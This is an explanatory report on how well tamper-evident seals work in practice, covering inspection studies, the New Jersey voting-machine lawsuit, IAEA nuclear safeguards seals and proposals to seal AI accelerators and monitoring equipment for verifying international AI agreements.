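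Unannounced tests during routine work would remove much of the distortion. But Johnston and Garcia report that realistic tests inside a large secure facility are usually difficult to arrange without alerting the staff.

### When tampering is rare

About half of the packages in Sneden's main test had been tampered with, a far higher share than an inspector or shopper is likely to meet. Psychologists have studied how the rarity of a target, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, affects people searching for it. These experiments did not involve seals and offer only an analogy. A searcher looks for a known kind of object among others, whereas a seal inspector has to judge whether a single object is what it appears to be, when someone may have worked to make it look right.

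People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Training does not seem to prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn and cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

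*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change reliably. The threshold for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

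Inspectors may also miss tampering because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If their explanation is right, a short test with alert inspectors will understate how much they miss during a long shift when tampering is rare.

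The threshold rose more when experimenters told people after each search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that being told repeatedly that nothing was there strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people applied a category more freely as it became rarer, perhaps because they began to doubt their idea of what belonged in it.

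This reversal might help explain why the clay-seal volunteers reported too many fakes, because their task was closer to sorting than to searching. But Johnston does not say whether they received feedback, and artificial paranoia would explain the result just as well.

Inspectors at work seldom learn that they missed tampering, but they are more likely to learn of a false alarm, because someone may open the container and find everything in order. This imbalance could make them increasingly reluctant to report tampering, but the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined were not designed to test that. Tampering with seals may also be much rarer than the targets in those studies. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of searches, and few went below 1%.

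An experiment on fruit inspection, also only an analogy, did not find a clear effect of scarcity. Esfandi, Afsar and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods*, asked 11 staff of a New Zealand research institute to look for small brown squares, which stood in for insect pests, on polystyrene mandarins. Of the 77 bags of 100 mandarins, five had no marked fruits and the others had either one to three or eight to ten. A different inspector examined each bag in each of five rounds.

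The inspectors found at least one marked fruit in 67% of the bags that had any, with no significant difference between the two levels (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence against an effect of scarcity. As Esfandi and colleagues acknowledge, the two levels were much closer together than those in earlier studies, and both were probably well above real infestation rates.

Their measure also makes the result hard to interpret. An inspector has more chances to find a marked fruit in a bag with nine than in a bag with two, even when searching both the same way. For marks of intermediate visibility, inspectors succeeded with 80% of the bags at the higher level and 67% at the lower level. Either a change in the inspectors' threshold or the difference in the number of chances could produce this gap, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

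### Training and reference samples

The fruit experiment is more informative about the effect of practice. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of unmarked fruits that inspectors wrongly selected fell from 6.1% to 3.1%. The share of marked fruits that they missed hardly changed, going from 37.9% to 39.5%, even though they had examples of the marks beside them throughout.

Esfandi and colleagues conclude that the inspectors learned what the marks looked like but still missed those they could not see. Inspectors found more than 90% of the large, dark marks but only 9% of the smallest, palest ones. If the same is true of seals, experience may stop inspectors from reporting harmless scratches without helping them see very subtle tampering. But the experiment gave every inspector examples, so it cannot show how much the examples helped.

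The training that Johnston and colleagues recommend for seal inspectors would plausibly help, but they base the recommendation on their experience as testers. They do not report a trial comparing trained with untrained inspectors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Having a genuine seal for comparison should help, because some differences are visible only side by side. In the clay experiment, the counterfeits were on average 7.5% or 9.5% smaller than the genuine impressions, depending on the material the team used. Johnston describes close comparison with an original as a reliable way to spot the counterfeits, and notes that a person without an original might not notice the difference.

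The experiment could have measured this benefit, because the team let volunteers keep the original in some trials but not in others. Johnston's account gives only the average error over all trials, so it does not show how much the original helped, or whether volunteers who kept it but did not know to check size did any better than the rest.

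## Seals in use on New Jersey voting machines

Few organisations publish how their staff fit, record and inspect seals. New Jersey's practices became public because a lawsuit over its voting machines brought the state's seals, paperwork and inspection routines before a judge.

In October 2004 a state assemblyman, Reed Gusciora, along with a voter and two peace groups, sued New Jersey over voting machines that kept votes only in electronic memory, with no paper record for the voter to check. By 2009, 18 of the state's 21 counties used the AVC Advantage, made by Sequoia Voting Systems. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was the plaintiffs' key expert witness. He also wrote much of the published account, alone or with colleagues, so it comes largely from one side of the case.

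*The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2009) reported that someone with access to the machine's circuit board could replace its program with one that miscounted votes. The state's witnesses did not dispute this, but the state argued that better physical security would keep intruders away from the board. Seals became the main part of that security.

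### One numbered strap

New Jersey law had for decades required officials to close each machine with a numbered seal after preparing it for an election. Appel described the rule in *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, a 2010 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He added that legislators can hardly specify in a statute how well such a seal must work.

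The seal was a plastic strap on the cartridge that stored the votes. Poll workers were supposed to write its number on the precinct's official report. Appel's colleague Ed Felten obtained dozens of these reports through an open-records request, and about half lacked the number, according to CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Even when the number was recorded, it was weak evidence against tampering, because counties tended to reuse the same serial numbers.

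After the February 2008 primary, at least 37 machines reported more votes in a party's contest than there were voters in it. The court then allowed Appel and five others to examine two machines and their software for 30 days. The strap did not secure the circuit board. The cover over the board had a hole for a seal, labelled "DO NOT REMOVE", but it was empty. Appel supposes that a technician had cut the seal off to change the batteries and nobody had replaced it.

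Sequoia's security literature listed a numbered seal on that cover. Appel (2007) had already found none on a machine he bought second-hand. A second-hand machine is poor evidence of how its previous owner sealed it, but the machines from New Jersey had no seal there either.

In his report to the court in September 2008, Appel listed five conditions that seals would have to meet to protect the program:

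- a seal is in place whenever an intruder might have access;
- nobody can remove it without leaving evidence;
- nobody can open the cover without removing it;
- written records reliably reveal a changed serial number;
- no duplicate seals with the same number exist.

He found that New Jersey met none of them. Only the second is mainly about how well the seal itself resists tampering. The rest depend on where officials put the seal, whether they keep it there and how they manage the serial numbers.

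### Three new sets in six months

Judge Linda Feinberg asked how the state intended to secure the machines. In response, the state added more seals for the November 2008 election: three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap, alongside the existing strap. Appel and colleagues say that the state relied on vendors' assurances that the seals were "tamper proof" and did not consult an independent expert.

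Appel had read the Los Alamos paper on 94 defeated seals but had never tried to defeat one. He bought samples, starting at about 50 cents each, and after about a day of experiments could defeat every type, according to his account in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* on the CITP Blog. His first attempt at removing and replacing the seals on the machine took about seven minutes, and he estimated that practice would more than halve the time, according to *Security Seals on AVC Advantage Voting Machines are Easily Defeated*, a December 2008 post on the same blog, then called Freedom to Tinker.

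The Los Alamos testers had studied seals for up to 15 years, but Appel defeated several common types as a newcomer. His result shows that defeating these seals doesn't always require long experience, although he was unusually capable and had a basement workshop and spare samples.

The state abandoned the tape, wire seal and screw cap within weeks and chose a different tape, a different screw cap and a small padlock seal. Appel needed a day or two to defeat these. In February 2009, under cross-examination, he removed and replaced them on a machine in the courtroom.

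In March, during the trial, the state changed the tape again and proposed adding superglue to two other seals. In CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, March 2009*, Appel objects that the glue would make tampering harder to notice because it sets differently each time, so an inspector would not know what an untouched seal should look like. The new tape left a residue that staff would have to clean off before applying a replacement. When Johnston demonstrated the cleaning in court, the court reporter had to leave the room because of the solvent fumes.

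The plaintiffs had brought Johnston in after the first rounds of changes, and he testified without pay. He demonstrated how to defeat every seal the state proposed and reported an attack that bypassed them all. The state planned to use six kinds of seals in nine places on each machine, but Johnston had never seen more than three on anything, including nuclear safeguards equipment. He argued that so many seals would reduce security because inspectors could check each one only briefly and would need training in every kind.

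Extra seals slow an intruder down and add chances to make a mistake, but inspecting them costs money. CITP Blog's *What an expert on seals has to say* reports Johnston's estimate that, under an earlier plan with four kinds of seal, inspecting the state's 10,000 machines would cost over $100,000 per election, not including training.

### What the courts decided

In February 2010, after a 25-day trial, Feinberg rejected the plaintiffs' constitutional and statutory claims, and the machines stayed in use. According to Yahoo News' *NJ Judge Issues Mixed Order* (2010), she discounted the researchers' demonstrations because she saw no evidence that anyone had compromised a Sequoia machine during an election.

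The judge accepted much of Johnston's argument about seals. She thought the state's latest seals would improve security, but held that they needed a written protocol to be effective. Her order, quoted in CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011*, directed the state to write one, with a training curriculum and standard procedures for recording serial numbers.

The state missed the July 2010 deadline. It then submitted an outline, which the court rejected, and in September a longer document, which the court also found inadequate. In October it got another 12 months and asked the court not to show its new proposals to the plaintiffs' experts. By March 2011 Feinberg had not decided whether the state had a protocol that satisfied her order, and in June she entered a final judgment. Appel says in Freedom to Tinker's *Appeal filed in NJ voting-machines lawsuit* that the state never complied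 and that the judge eventually gave up. The appeal court's more neutral account mentions only a series of compliance hearings.

The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court largely upheld the trial judge's decision in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie* (2013). By then the state reported that it had trained 143 county election staff and set up a computer system to track every machine and its seals. The system could solve the problem of missing seal numbers if staff enter and check the numbers. It would not help an inspector recognise a seal that someone had removed and put back, because the number would still match.

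The appeal judges agreed with Feinberg that a successful attack in real life was unlikely, pointing out that Appel's team of experts had worked on the machines for a month. This is a fair point about the fraudulent program, which took skill to write, but a weaker one about the seals, which Appel learned to defeat by himself in a few days. An intruder would still need time alone with a machine, but that may not have been hard to get. Trucking contractors delivered the machines to polling places days before an election, and Appel and colleagues published a photograph of four machines unattended in a place open to the public. Feinberg had ordered better security for machines at this stage too.

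### Weak devices and missing inspection

Appel concluded in a 2011 case study that New Jersey's protocols for using seals had been "not at all effective", according to his summary in *Studies of Voting Technology*. The conclusion has two grounds, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

The evidence that the seals were weak comes from demonstrations by the plaintiffs' two experts. Neither reported a blind test with inspectors, so the evidence resembles the Los Alamos defeats that users accepted after seeing them performed. Appel judged that the inspections most states use would almost certainly miss his tampering. His judgement has some support, because the state replaced its seals after each of his first two demonstrations instead of showing that its inspectors could detect the tampering.

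The evidence that inspection was missing is stronger because much of it came from the state. The state's precinct reports lacked the seal numbers, and according to Appel and colleagues, its election officials' testimony showed that it had no protocol for inspecting seals. The court then rejected the state's attempts to write one. The lack of inspection also matters more in practice, because an intruder can simply break a seal that nobody checks.

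Maryland had a similar problem. Avi Rubin, a computer security researcher, worked in 2006 at a polling place there that protected its memory cards with tape that changes appearance when peeled. The chief election judge removed the tape a couple of times to deal with faulty machines, then put it back. Rubin could not tell the replaced tape from undisturbed tape. After handling some samples, he believed he could with great concentration, but he did not see the poll workers take that kind of care.

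Inspectors need to know what to do when they find a broken seal. Election officials can count votes that may be false or throw out votes that may be genuine, and a machine without paper leaves no second record to check. Rerunning an election is rare and costly. A strict rule against accepting votes from machines with broken seals could let anyone discredit a result by breaking seals openly. In a post on Freedom to Tinker, Appel suspects that officials most often fail to notice a broken seal and next most often notice but keep quiet, though this is a guess and he gives no count of cases. Feinberg's instructions for the protocol covered training and serial numbers but not what to do about broken seals.

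### A comparison from Chicago

*Vulnerability Assessment and Security Audit of Election Day Polling Place Procedures* (Meroni, 2011) describes similar gaps in Chicago. Defend the Vote, an Illinois campaign group run by Meroni, sent more than 20 poll watchers to 239 precincts during a city council runoff on 5 April 2011. They checked 13 tasks, based mainly on the election board's handbook for polling-place staff.

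They found ballot boxes unsealed 59% of the time. In 215 precincts, staff failed at least one task the group considered critical to the vote, and only 21 precincts had no errors. Chicago's record-keeping was worse than New Jersey's. New Jersey poll workers often left the space for the seal number blank, but Meroni found no form in Chicago for recording it at all. When the board later audited a sample of precincts, its staff wrote down the number on each ballot case but had no earlier number to compare it with.

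A Chicago election official told the group that the seals on the large containers that carry voting equipment were used to show warehouse staff that a container was ready to ship. A seal used this way works as a packing label, and staff who found one missing would be more likely to suspect unfinished packing than a break-in.

The audit's exact rates are uncertain. Two officials of the Chicago Republican Party helped to run it, and the group had four days to plan. It covered seven of the 14 wards that were voting because the group could not get credentials for others, so the precincts were not a random sample. Watchers did not press staff who were reluctant to answer, and the percentages leave out unanswered questions. The finding that forms were missing is better supported, because the group also checked the board's paperwork and training manuals.

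### Whether anyone altered an election

Neither study shows actual tampering. Meroni's audit was not designed to detect fraud, and the New Jersey plaintiffs produced no evidence of an attack on a machine in a real election. But the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring when half the seal numbers are missing, nobody inspects the seals and there is no paper record to recount.

In a June 2011 election in Cumberland County, New Jersey, a county official programmed a voting machine with two pairs of candidates in each other's places, so each pair received the other's votes. Only 43 people voted, and the apparent losers collected sworn statements from at least 28 who said they had voted for them. A judge ordered a new election, which the apparent losers won. The appeal court said the error would never have been discovered in an election with 10,000 votes.

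Appel thinks fraud probably did not occur in that case, and no seal could have prevented the county office's mistake. An intact seal is no evidence that the contents were correct when someone closed the machine, and Appel notes that a perfect seal would protect a fraudulent program as well as a legitimate one. Checking the contents is a separate task, and Johnston and Warner (2011), in *Summary of Common Security Mistakes*, list failing to take apart and inspect enough machines before and after voting as a common mistake in election security.

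### Who needs to be convinced

Appel argues in CITP Blog's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) that a railway or warehouse operator uses seals for its own assurance, whereas election seals must also convince the losing side. The officials who fit and inspect them work for a government that the votes may remove, so their word is not enough. Appel contrasts seals with a typical polling place of the 1890s, where witnesses from every party saw that the ballot box was empty, watched it all day and heard a bell ring as each ballot went in. They didn't need a seal because the box never left their sight.

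Once officials store the box or machine out of view, witnesses have to rely on a seal. Appel concludes that party observers and members of the public would need training in detecting tampering with the particular seals in use, and a chance to debate whether those seals were good enough. He knew of no place that had tried this and doubted it was practical.

Such training would conflict with the Los Alamos team's practice of keeping its methods secret, which Johnston also followed in New Jersey. He left his methods out of his public report, and on his advice the plaintiffs removed them from the released version of *Plaintiffs' Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2009).

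## Seals in treaty verification, from nuclear material to AI hardware

New Jersey's seals had to satisfy voters who might not trust the officials running the election. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task, because the state they are checking owns the material and the building where their cameras are mounted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. An inspector verifies the contents of a container, seals it and leaves. The next visit may be three years later, according to the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*, a 2020 call for ideas for a better seal. If the seal is intact, the inspector can rely on the earlier check instead of opening the container and measuring the contents again. The agency calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge". It also seals hatches, critical equipment and the monitoring instruments that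 inspectors leave behind.

In an article about its newest seal, the IAEA states that an inspector who verifies that a seal is untampered knows that nobody has touched the material. That is a little too strong, since somebody could have defeated the seal and left it looking intact. The agency uses seals alongside cameras, radiation measurements and the state's own accounts of its material.

### When the state is the adversary

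Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, argue that treaty inspection and ordinary security are very different activities, although they share a name and some equipment.

| | Domestic security | International safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Likely adversary | A thief, terrorist or disloyal employee | The state under inspection |
| Owner of the building and material | The side that relies on the seals | The adversary |
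| Adversary's resources | Usually modest | Those of a whole country |
| Adversary's access | None, or limited if an employee | Constant and often unsupervised |
| Who fits the seals | The owner's staff | Inspectors, or the adversary's staff while inspectors watch |
| Response to an alarm | Seconds to minutes | Often months, after long analysis |

Johnston and Maerli estimate, based on numbers of people alone, that a state can command a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. It can hire experts in electronics, encryption and covert entry. It may also insist on understanding and approving any device that inspectors bring into its facilities, because of legitimate concerns about safety and espionage. A treaty seal therefore has to be effective against an adversary that knows how it works.

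An employee who steals plutonium betrays the state, but one who helps hide a treaty violation may be following its orders. Such an employee faces far less physical or legal danger than a thief. The state itself may escape punishment through bargaining and delay, and Johnston and Maerli note that no sanctions for safeguards violations were fixed in advance.

Fear of espionage can also keep inspectors from handling containers, so they have to watch the facility's staff attach or remove the seals. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, say that few seals, if any, allow for an installer who wants the seal to fail. They recommend their own anti-evidence seals for this problem, along with challenge inspections and rules for keeping the used parts. They also criticise the IAEA for doing few or no background checks on its inspectors and on the staff who interpret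 inspection data.

Treaty inspectors are better placed to report a broken seal than domestic security staff are. A guard's report may embarrass a supervisor, whereas the IAEA employs inspectors to find problems and should, at least in theory, welcome their reports. But accusing a government has serious political consequences, so the agency needs stronger evidence than a warehouse manager would, and an ambiguous scratch on a seal is unlikely to be enough.

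A state can also keep inspectors away. Iran suspended access to nuclear sites in mid-2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring there that was continuing in June 2026. Earlier in 2026, the IAEA warned that its loss of continuity of knowledge needed attention "with the utmost urgency", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By then, Iran had let inspectors into each unaffected facility at least once since June 2025.

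Refusing access doesn't defeat a seal, because everyone can see the refusal. But it stops the inspector from reading whatever evidence the seal holds, and the agency may be unable to determine later what happened while access was denied.

### The metal seal

The IAEA has used the same basic seal since the 1960s, a wire loop whose ends sit inside a coin-sized case of copper and brass. The inspector threads the wire through the container's fastening and snaps the case's cap onto its base, after which the seal can't be reused.

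Each seal has a number. Before a seal leaves Vienna, agency staff also scratch and solder its inside surfaces to create a hard-to-copy pattern, which they photograph. At a later inspection, an inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph.

The full result comes only after the inspector has left the site, and the work is expensive. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials cost perhaps a dollar but that examining the returned seals occupies about two staff members. They study and feel each seal for signs of tampering, which Smartt called relatively subjective. Comparing the marks is more objective, but it mainly shows whether the seal is the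 same one, not whether someone opened and repaired it.

The agency has other seals for other purposes. *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a talk by Hymel (2014), describes the Cobra, a fibre-optic loop that inspectors can check on site from a photograph of the light passing through partly cut fibres. It costs about $100, while electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars.

The published counts cover different years and different kinds of seal.

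| Year | What the figure covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | Passive seals (no power supply) put into use per year | About 30,000 | Hymel |
| About 2006 | Active (powered) seals | About 2,000 | Hymel |
| 2014 | Metal seals used per year | About 18,000 | Hymel |
| 2014 | Cobra seals used per year | About 1,200 | Hymel |
| 2020 | Metal seals distributed and verified per year | Over 15,000 | IAEA |
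| 2021 | Seals verified | 27,900 | IAEA |
| 2021 | Seals verified | Over 17,000 | Nuclear Engineering International |

The two figures for 2021 disagree, although the magazine also attributes its number to the IAEA. The lower figure is close to the other counts of metal seals, so it may leave out other types of seal. All these numbers measure how much sealing and checking the agency does, not how many seals had signs of tampering or how many times staff wrongly suspected it.

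### A seal that inspectors can check on site

By 2020 the IAEA wanted a replacement seal, and it invited companies and individuals to submit proposals by July of that year. It published about 40 requirements. The seal should have a unique identity and show tampering clearly, and inspectors should be able to attach it with few or no tools and verify it in place. The wire should also stay in place under a constant load of up to 30 kg.

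In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, IAEA staff Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) describe a balance between cost, security and usability. They also found it hard to replace a seal that had become so much a part of safeguards culture over more than 50 years.

The agency announced the result, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, designed by its own staff, in 2022. The seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its parts, and needs no battery or maintenance. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it, using a handheld reader with a special lens and light, then photographs it again at the next visit and compares the images. The software also records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. Inspectors used to note these details by hand.

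The software produces this record as part of the check, so an inspector is less likely to forget it than New Jersey's poll workers were.

Checking on site also gives inspectors a result while they can still look around and ask questions, but it makes them more dependent on the reader. A member of the project team said that the reader makes tampering immediately obvious, but Johnston has warned that inspectors trust such readers too much. A blind test with IAEA inspectors and attacked seals could show how often they miss tampering, but none appears to be public. The agency did test prototypes in the field and under extreme conditions, according to an article in its magazine that describes the tests only in general terms (IAEA, 2022). Such trials are good evidence that a seal will survive heat, cold and rough handling, but not that it will resist an expert attacker.

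The replacement has been slow. The IAEA made a small number of the new seals for early use and planned to expand from 2023. In August 2025, three years after the announcement, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one, but did not give the number of each in use. The agency does not appear to have published a figure since, so the old seal's share in 2026 is unknown.

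According to the same report, a new electronic seal had begun to replace an older model and was in use at eight facilities in four states. Some stores of nuclear material now also have laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

The IAEA also reported that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems had been available more than 99.9% of the time. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. This reliability mattered in Ukraine, where inspectors could not always reach the sites, but the figure does not measure how often a skilled intruder would get past working equipment.

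### What the defeats at Los Alamos show about nuclear seals

By 2006 the Los Alamos team had defeated 244 seals, most of them within minutes, and 46 of the 244 were in nuclear use somewhere. A year earlier, Johnston and colleagues had put the number in nuclear use at "at least 20", plus others under consideration for it.

The 46 seals are about 19% of the collection, and all of them failed, which is a serious warning. Nuclear users had evidently not found a class of seal that these testers could not defeat. But the count includes seals in domestic use, such as those on containers at a country's own plants. The team did not publish a list, so it is unclear how many of the 46 the IAEA used.

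The team also did not publish what level of inspection each of the 46 defeats would survive. This matters for the metal seal because staff at headquarters in Vienna open it and examine the inside. They might detect an attack that fooled an inspector in a dim storage hall.

In another criticism, Johnston and Maerli argue that the IAEA has long adopted technology developed for domestic use, usually in the United States, with little or no modification. Their examples are two American seals, the metal seal and the T-1. Staff at US national laboratories replied that the IAEA had adopted the seals only after modifications. Johnston's team examined the modified seals and found the changes very minor.

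The history doesn't prove that the metal seal is weak. A seal designed to detect tampering by a dishonest employee might also detect tampering by a government, and the IAEA added its own procedure for checking the seal. But Johnston and Maerli argued that nobody should assume it works against governments without a new analysis. They applied the same argument to the IAEA's practice of leaving instruments unattended in the facilities it inspects, often protected by seals that they considered too weak for the purpose.

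The criticism applies less to the new seal. IAEA engineers designed it for treaty inspections from the start, to requirements that Smartt describes as stricter than those commercial products meet. The design's origin does not show whether the seal is also harder to defeat.

### How the IAEA approves a seal

The IAEA requires a positive result from a vulnerability assessment, among many other conditions, before it deploys a seal, according to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

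An assessment at the end of development can come too late. By then governments have paid for years of work, and a bad result means more delay and expense, or the loss of the whole project. This also makes a bad result unwelcome, although the paper does not suggest that anyone has suppressed one.

Brockman and colleagues recommend including assessors in the design team from the earliest stage, an idea the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. The assessors can then point out weaknesses while they are still cheap to remove. This method costs more and delays deployment. The IAEA obtained an improved adhesive label, the VOID-3 seal, this way.

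Early assessment addresses one of the complaints from Los Alamos, that users rarely acted on a weakness even when the remedy was simple. A designer can make the change before anyone has bought the product. But assessors who helped design a seal are no longer outsiders and may be less likely to see its flaws, so an independent test of the finished seal would still be useful.

Another precaution is to replace seal types periodically, which Smartt's 2025 Sandia report, *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, recommends to counter adversaries' efforts to defeat them. A state that has had a seal on its premises for decades has had that long to study it. By that standard, the IAEA has kept its metal seal in use for a very long time, even allowing for the changes it has made to the seal.

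Sandia developed its own candidate seal in parallel with the IAEA's, using the published requirements as a guide. The Puck is a round seal 30 mm across that contains L-DOPA, a chemical that darkens permanently when air reaches it. Damage to the seal therefore leaves a stain that inspectors don't have to search for. The stain can appear within an hour and is very easy to see after a day. Coloured beads inside form a random pattern that identifies each seal.

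This design addresses the weakest part of the metal seal's inspection, the subjective search for slight signs of tampering. But a more sensitive seal can also create false alarms. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) describes early trials in which air sometimes leaked in around the plug or along the wire, although nobody had attacked the seal. The team had to fix such leaks because a seal that darkens by itself would cast suspicion on an innocent state.

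Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also built a version with a chip that transmits its identity over a short distance and monitors the wire. This would let inspectors stay farther from spent nuclear fuel. Sandia has designed and tested prototypes of both versions, but the IAEA is not a customer.

Most detailed results of safeguards assessments are confidential, for the same reason that the Los Alamos team withheld its methods. Outsiders may know that the IAEA requires a positive result, but not how much time and money the assessors had, which attacks they tried, what they counted as a pass or how often inspectors noticed the tampering, so they cannot tell whether the new seal is stronger than the old one. They also cannot infer from the Los Alamos count that the seals now in use are easy to defeat, because the IAEA may have fixed the weaknesses or added checks that detect attacks exploiting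 them.

### Why anyone would seal AI hardware

Several research groups have looked to nuclear safeguards for ways to verify an international agreement on AI, which might limit the training of very large models or forbid certain uses. The chips that train and run these models, called accelerators, sit in data centres that belong to the country or company under inspection. As in nuclear safeguards, inspectors would have to work in a building controlled by the party that might cheat.

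Nuclear material under seal is supposed to stay where it is, so opening its container is suspicious. An accelerator, however, is meant to run all day, and its owner could break an agreement by giving it a forbidden task without opening the chip's case. A seal on the case would stay intact and would not record the violation.

Seals can still show that nobody has altered a chip whose built-in security features are meant to report or limit its use, or that nobody has interfered with separate monitoring equipment. The IAEA already uses seals to protect its own monitoring instruments, the practice that Johnston and Maerli considered most doubtful.

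### Enclosures around the chip

Proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would put a security processor next to the accelerator to enforce rules or produce trustworthy records of what the chip has done. The owner has physical possession of the chip, so the processor needs a protective enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares tamper-evident enclosures, which keep a record for an inspector to find, as a seal does, with tamper-responsive ones, which disable the accelerator when someone interferes with it.

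The paper suggests that evidence alone could be enough where inspectors can reach the accelerators and nobody has to stop the misuse immediately. Iran's suspension of inspections shows that the access condition is hard to meet. If a government expels the inspectors, a tamper-evident chip that has been opened keeps working and nobody sees the evidence. A tamper-responsive chip would stop working when opened, even if inspectors never returned, but a faulty sensor could disable or destroy expensive equipment that nobody had touched.

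A third option in the paper resembles the anti-evidence seal. The enclosure has small physical irregularities that a circuit measures and turns into a secret key. Tampering changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function.

Small security processors for encryption already come in tamper-responsive enclosures, and a US certification scheme, FIPS 140, measures their physical defences. An enclosure for an AI accelerator would have to fit a different shape and get rid of far more heat, and the paper treats adapting the technology as a possibility that needs engineering work.

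The security features already in accelerators offer less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that existing features do not protect a chip's operation from physical attack. It argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries into three tiers. The weakest mostly attack software, and current techniques can in principle deal with them. Physical attacks become realistic for more capable adversaries. Johnston and Maerli drew much the same distinction between a thief and a state, and a chip that is adequate against a thief may not be adequate against a state.

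*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of chips that destroy themselves when tampered with as medium, and estimates that they are one to five years away. It considers a secure identity for each chip easier, at one to three years, and warns that an ordinary serial number would not hold up against an adversary. These are rough judgements about research that had not yet been done, and no test supports them.

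*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research into using specialised seals and cameras to make chips already in data centres tamper-evident. It lists this among the first projects that researchers could take up.

### Seals on monitoring equipment

Other proposals monitor network cables instead of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, could record a random sample of the traffic between AI servers. To make sure that nobody had interfered with the taps, the inspecting side could rely on suppliers it trusts, examination of the devices by both sides, and tamper-evident enclosures, a random sample of which would be routinely inspected. Ideally, according to the paper, the taps would also have protection that prevents tampering as well as revealing it.

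The most detailed plan is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Its taps would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. Only the hashes would leave the building. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. Computers in an isolated room on site would then repeat the calculation to check whether the chips had done what the operator claimed.

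In this design the evidence reaches the inspecting side almost at once, so a later intruder cannot erase it. If a tap stopped transmitting, the inspectors would notice the missing hashes, much as headquarters would notice missing "all OK" signals in the Los Alamos truck trial. The tap and its wiring remain vulnerable, since they have to stay in the operator's building.

Cankaya does not trust seals to protect them. The plan treats physical security as a precondition and rules out relying on tamper-evident seals as the only defence. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would continuously watch:

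- who enters the data centre and which devices they handle;
- the cables of the taps and other sensors;
- the outer perimeter;
- radio and sound signals from the servers.

Inspectors would check seals only occasionally, on randomly chosen devices that have them. Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. This is partly because a state can secretly rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment and use only those that work reliably.

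A plan that uses cameras to make up for weak seals also needs a way to protect the cameras. In 2003, Johnston and Maerli described protecting cameras inside an adversary's building as a largely unsolved problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes on-site inspections by the US export-control agency or accredited auditors, ideally using the IAEA's purpose-built cameras. It found that these are not commercially available, so it suggests an ordinary security camera with some digital safeguards.

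### How much random inspection can achieve

Both plans for monitoring equipment depend on random inspection, which works well if each check is reliable. Cankaya gives the standard formula. Suppose someone has tampered with a share *p* of the devices and inspectors examine *n* at random. If inspectors never miss tampering on a device they examine, the chance of finding at least one tampered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of devices affected and 300 checks, the chance is about 95%.

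The record of seals gives little support to that proviso. If inspectors notice the tampering on only a share *d* of the affected devices they examine, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, assuming misses are independent. At *d* = 50%, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting any tampering. At *d* = 10%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

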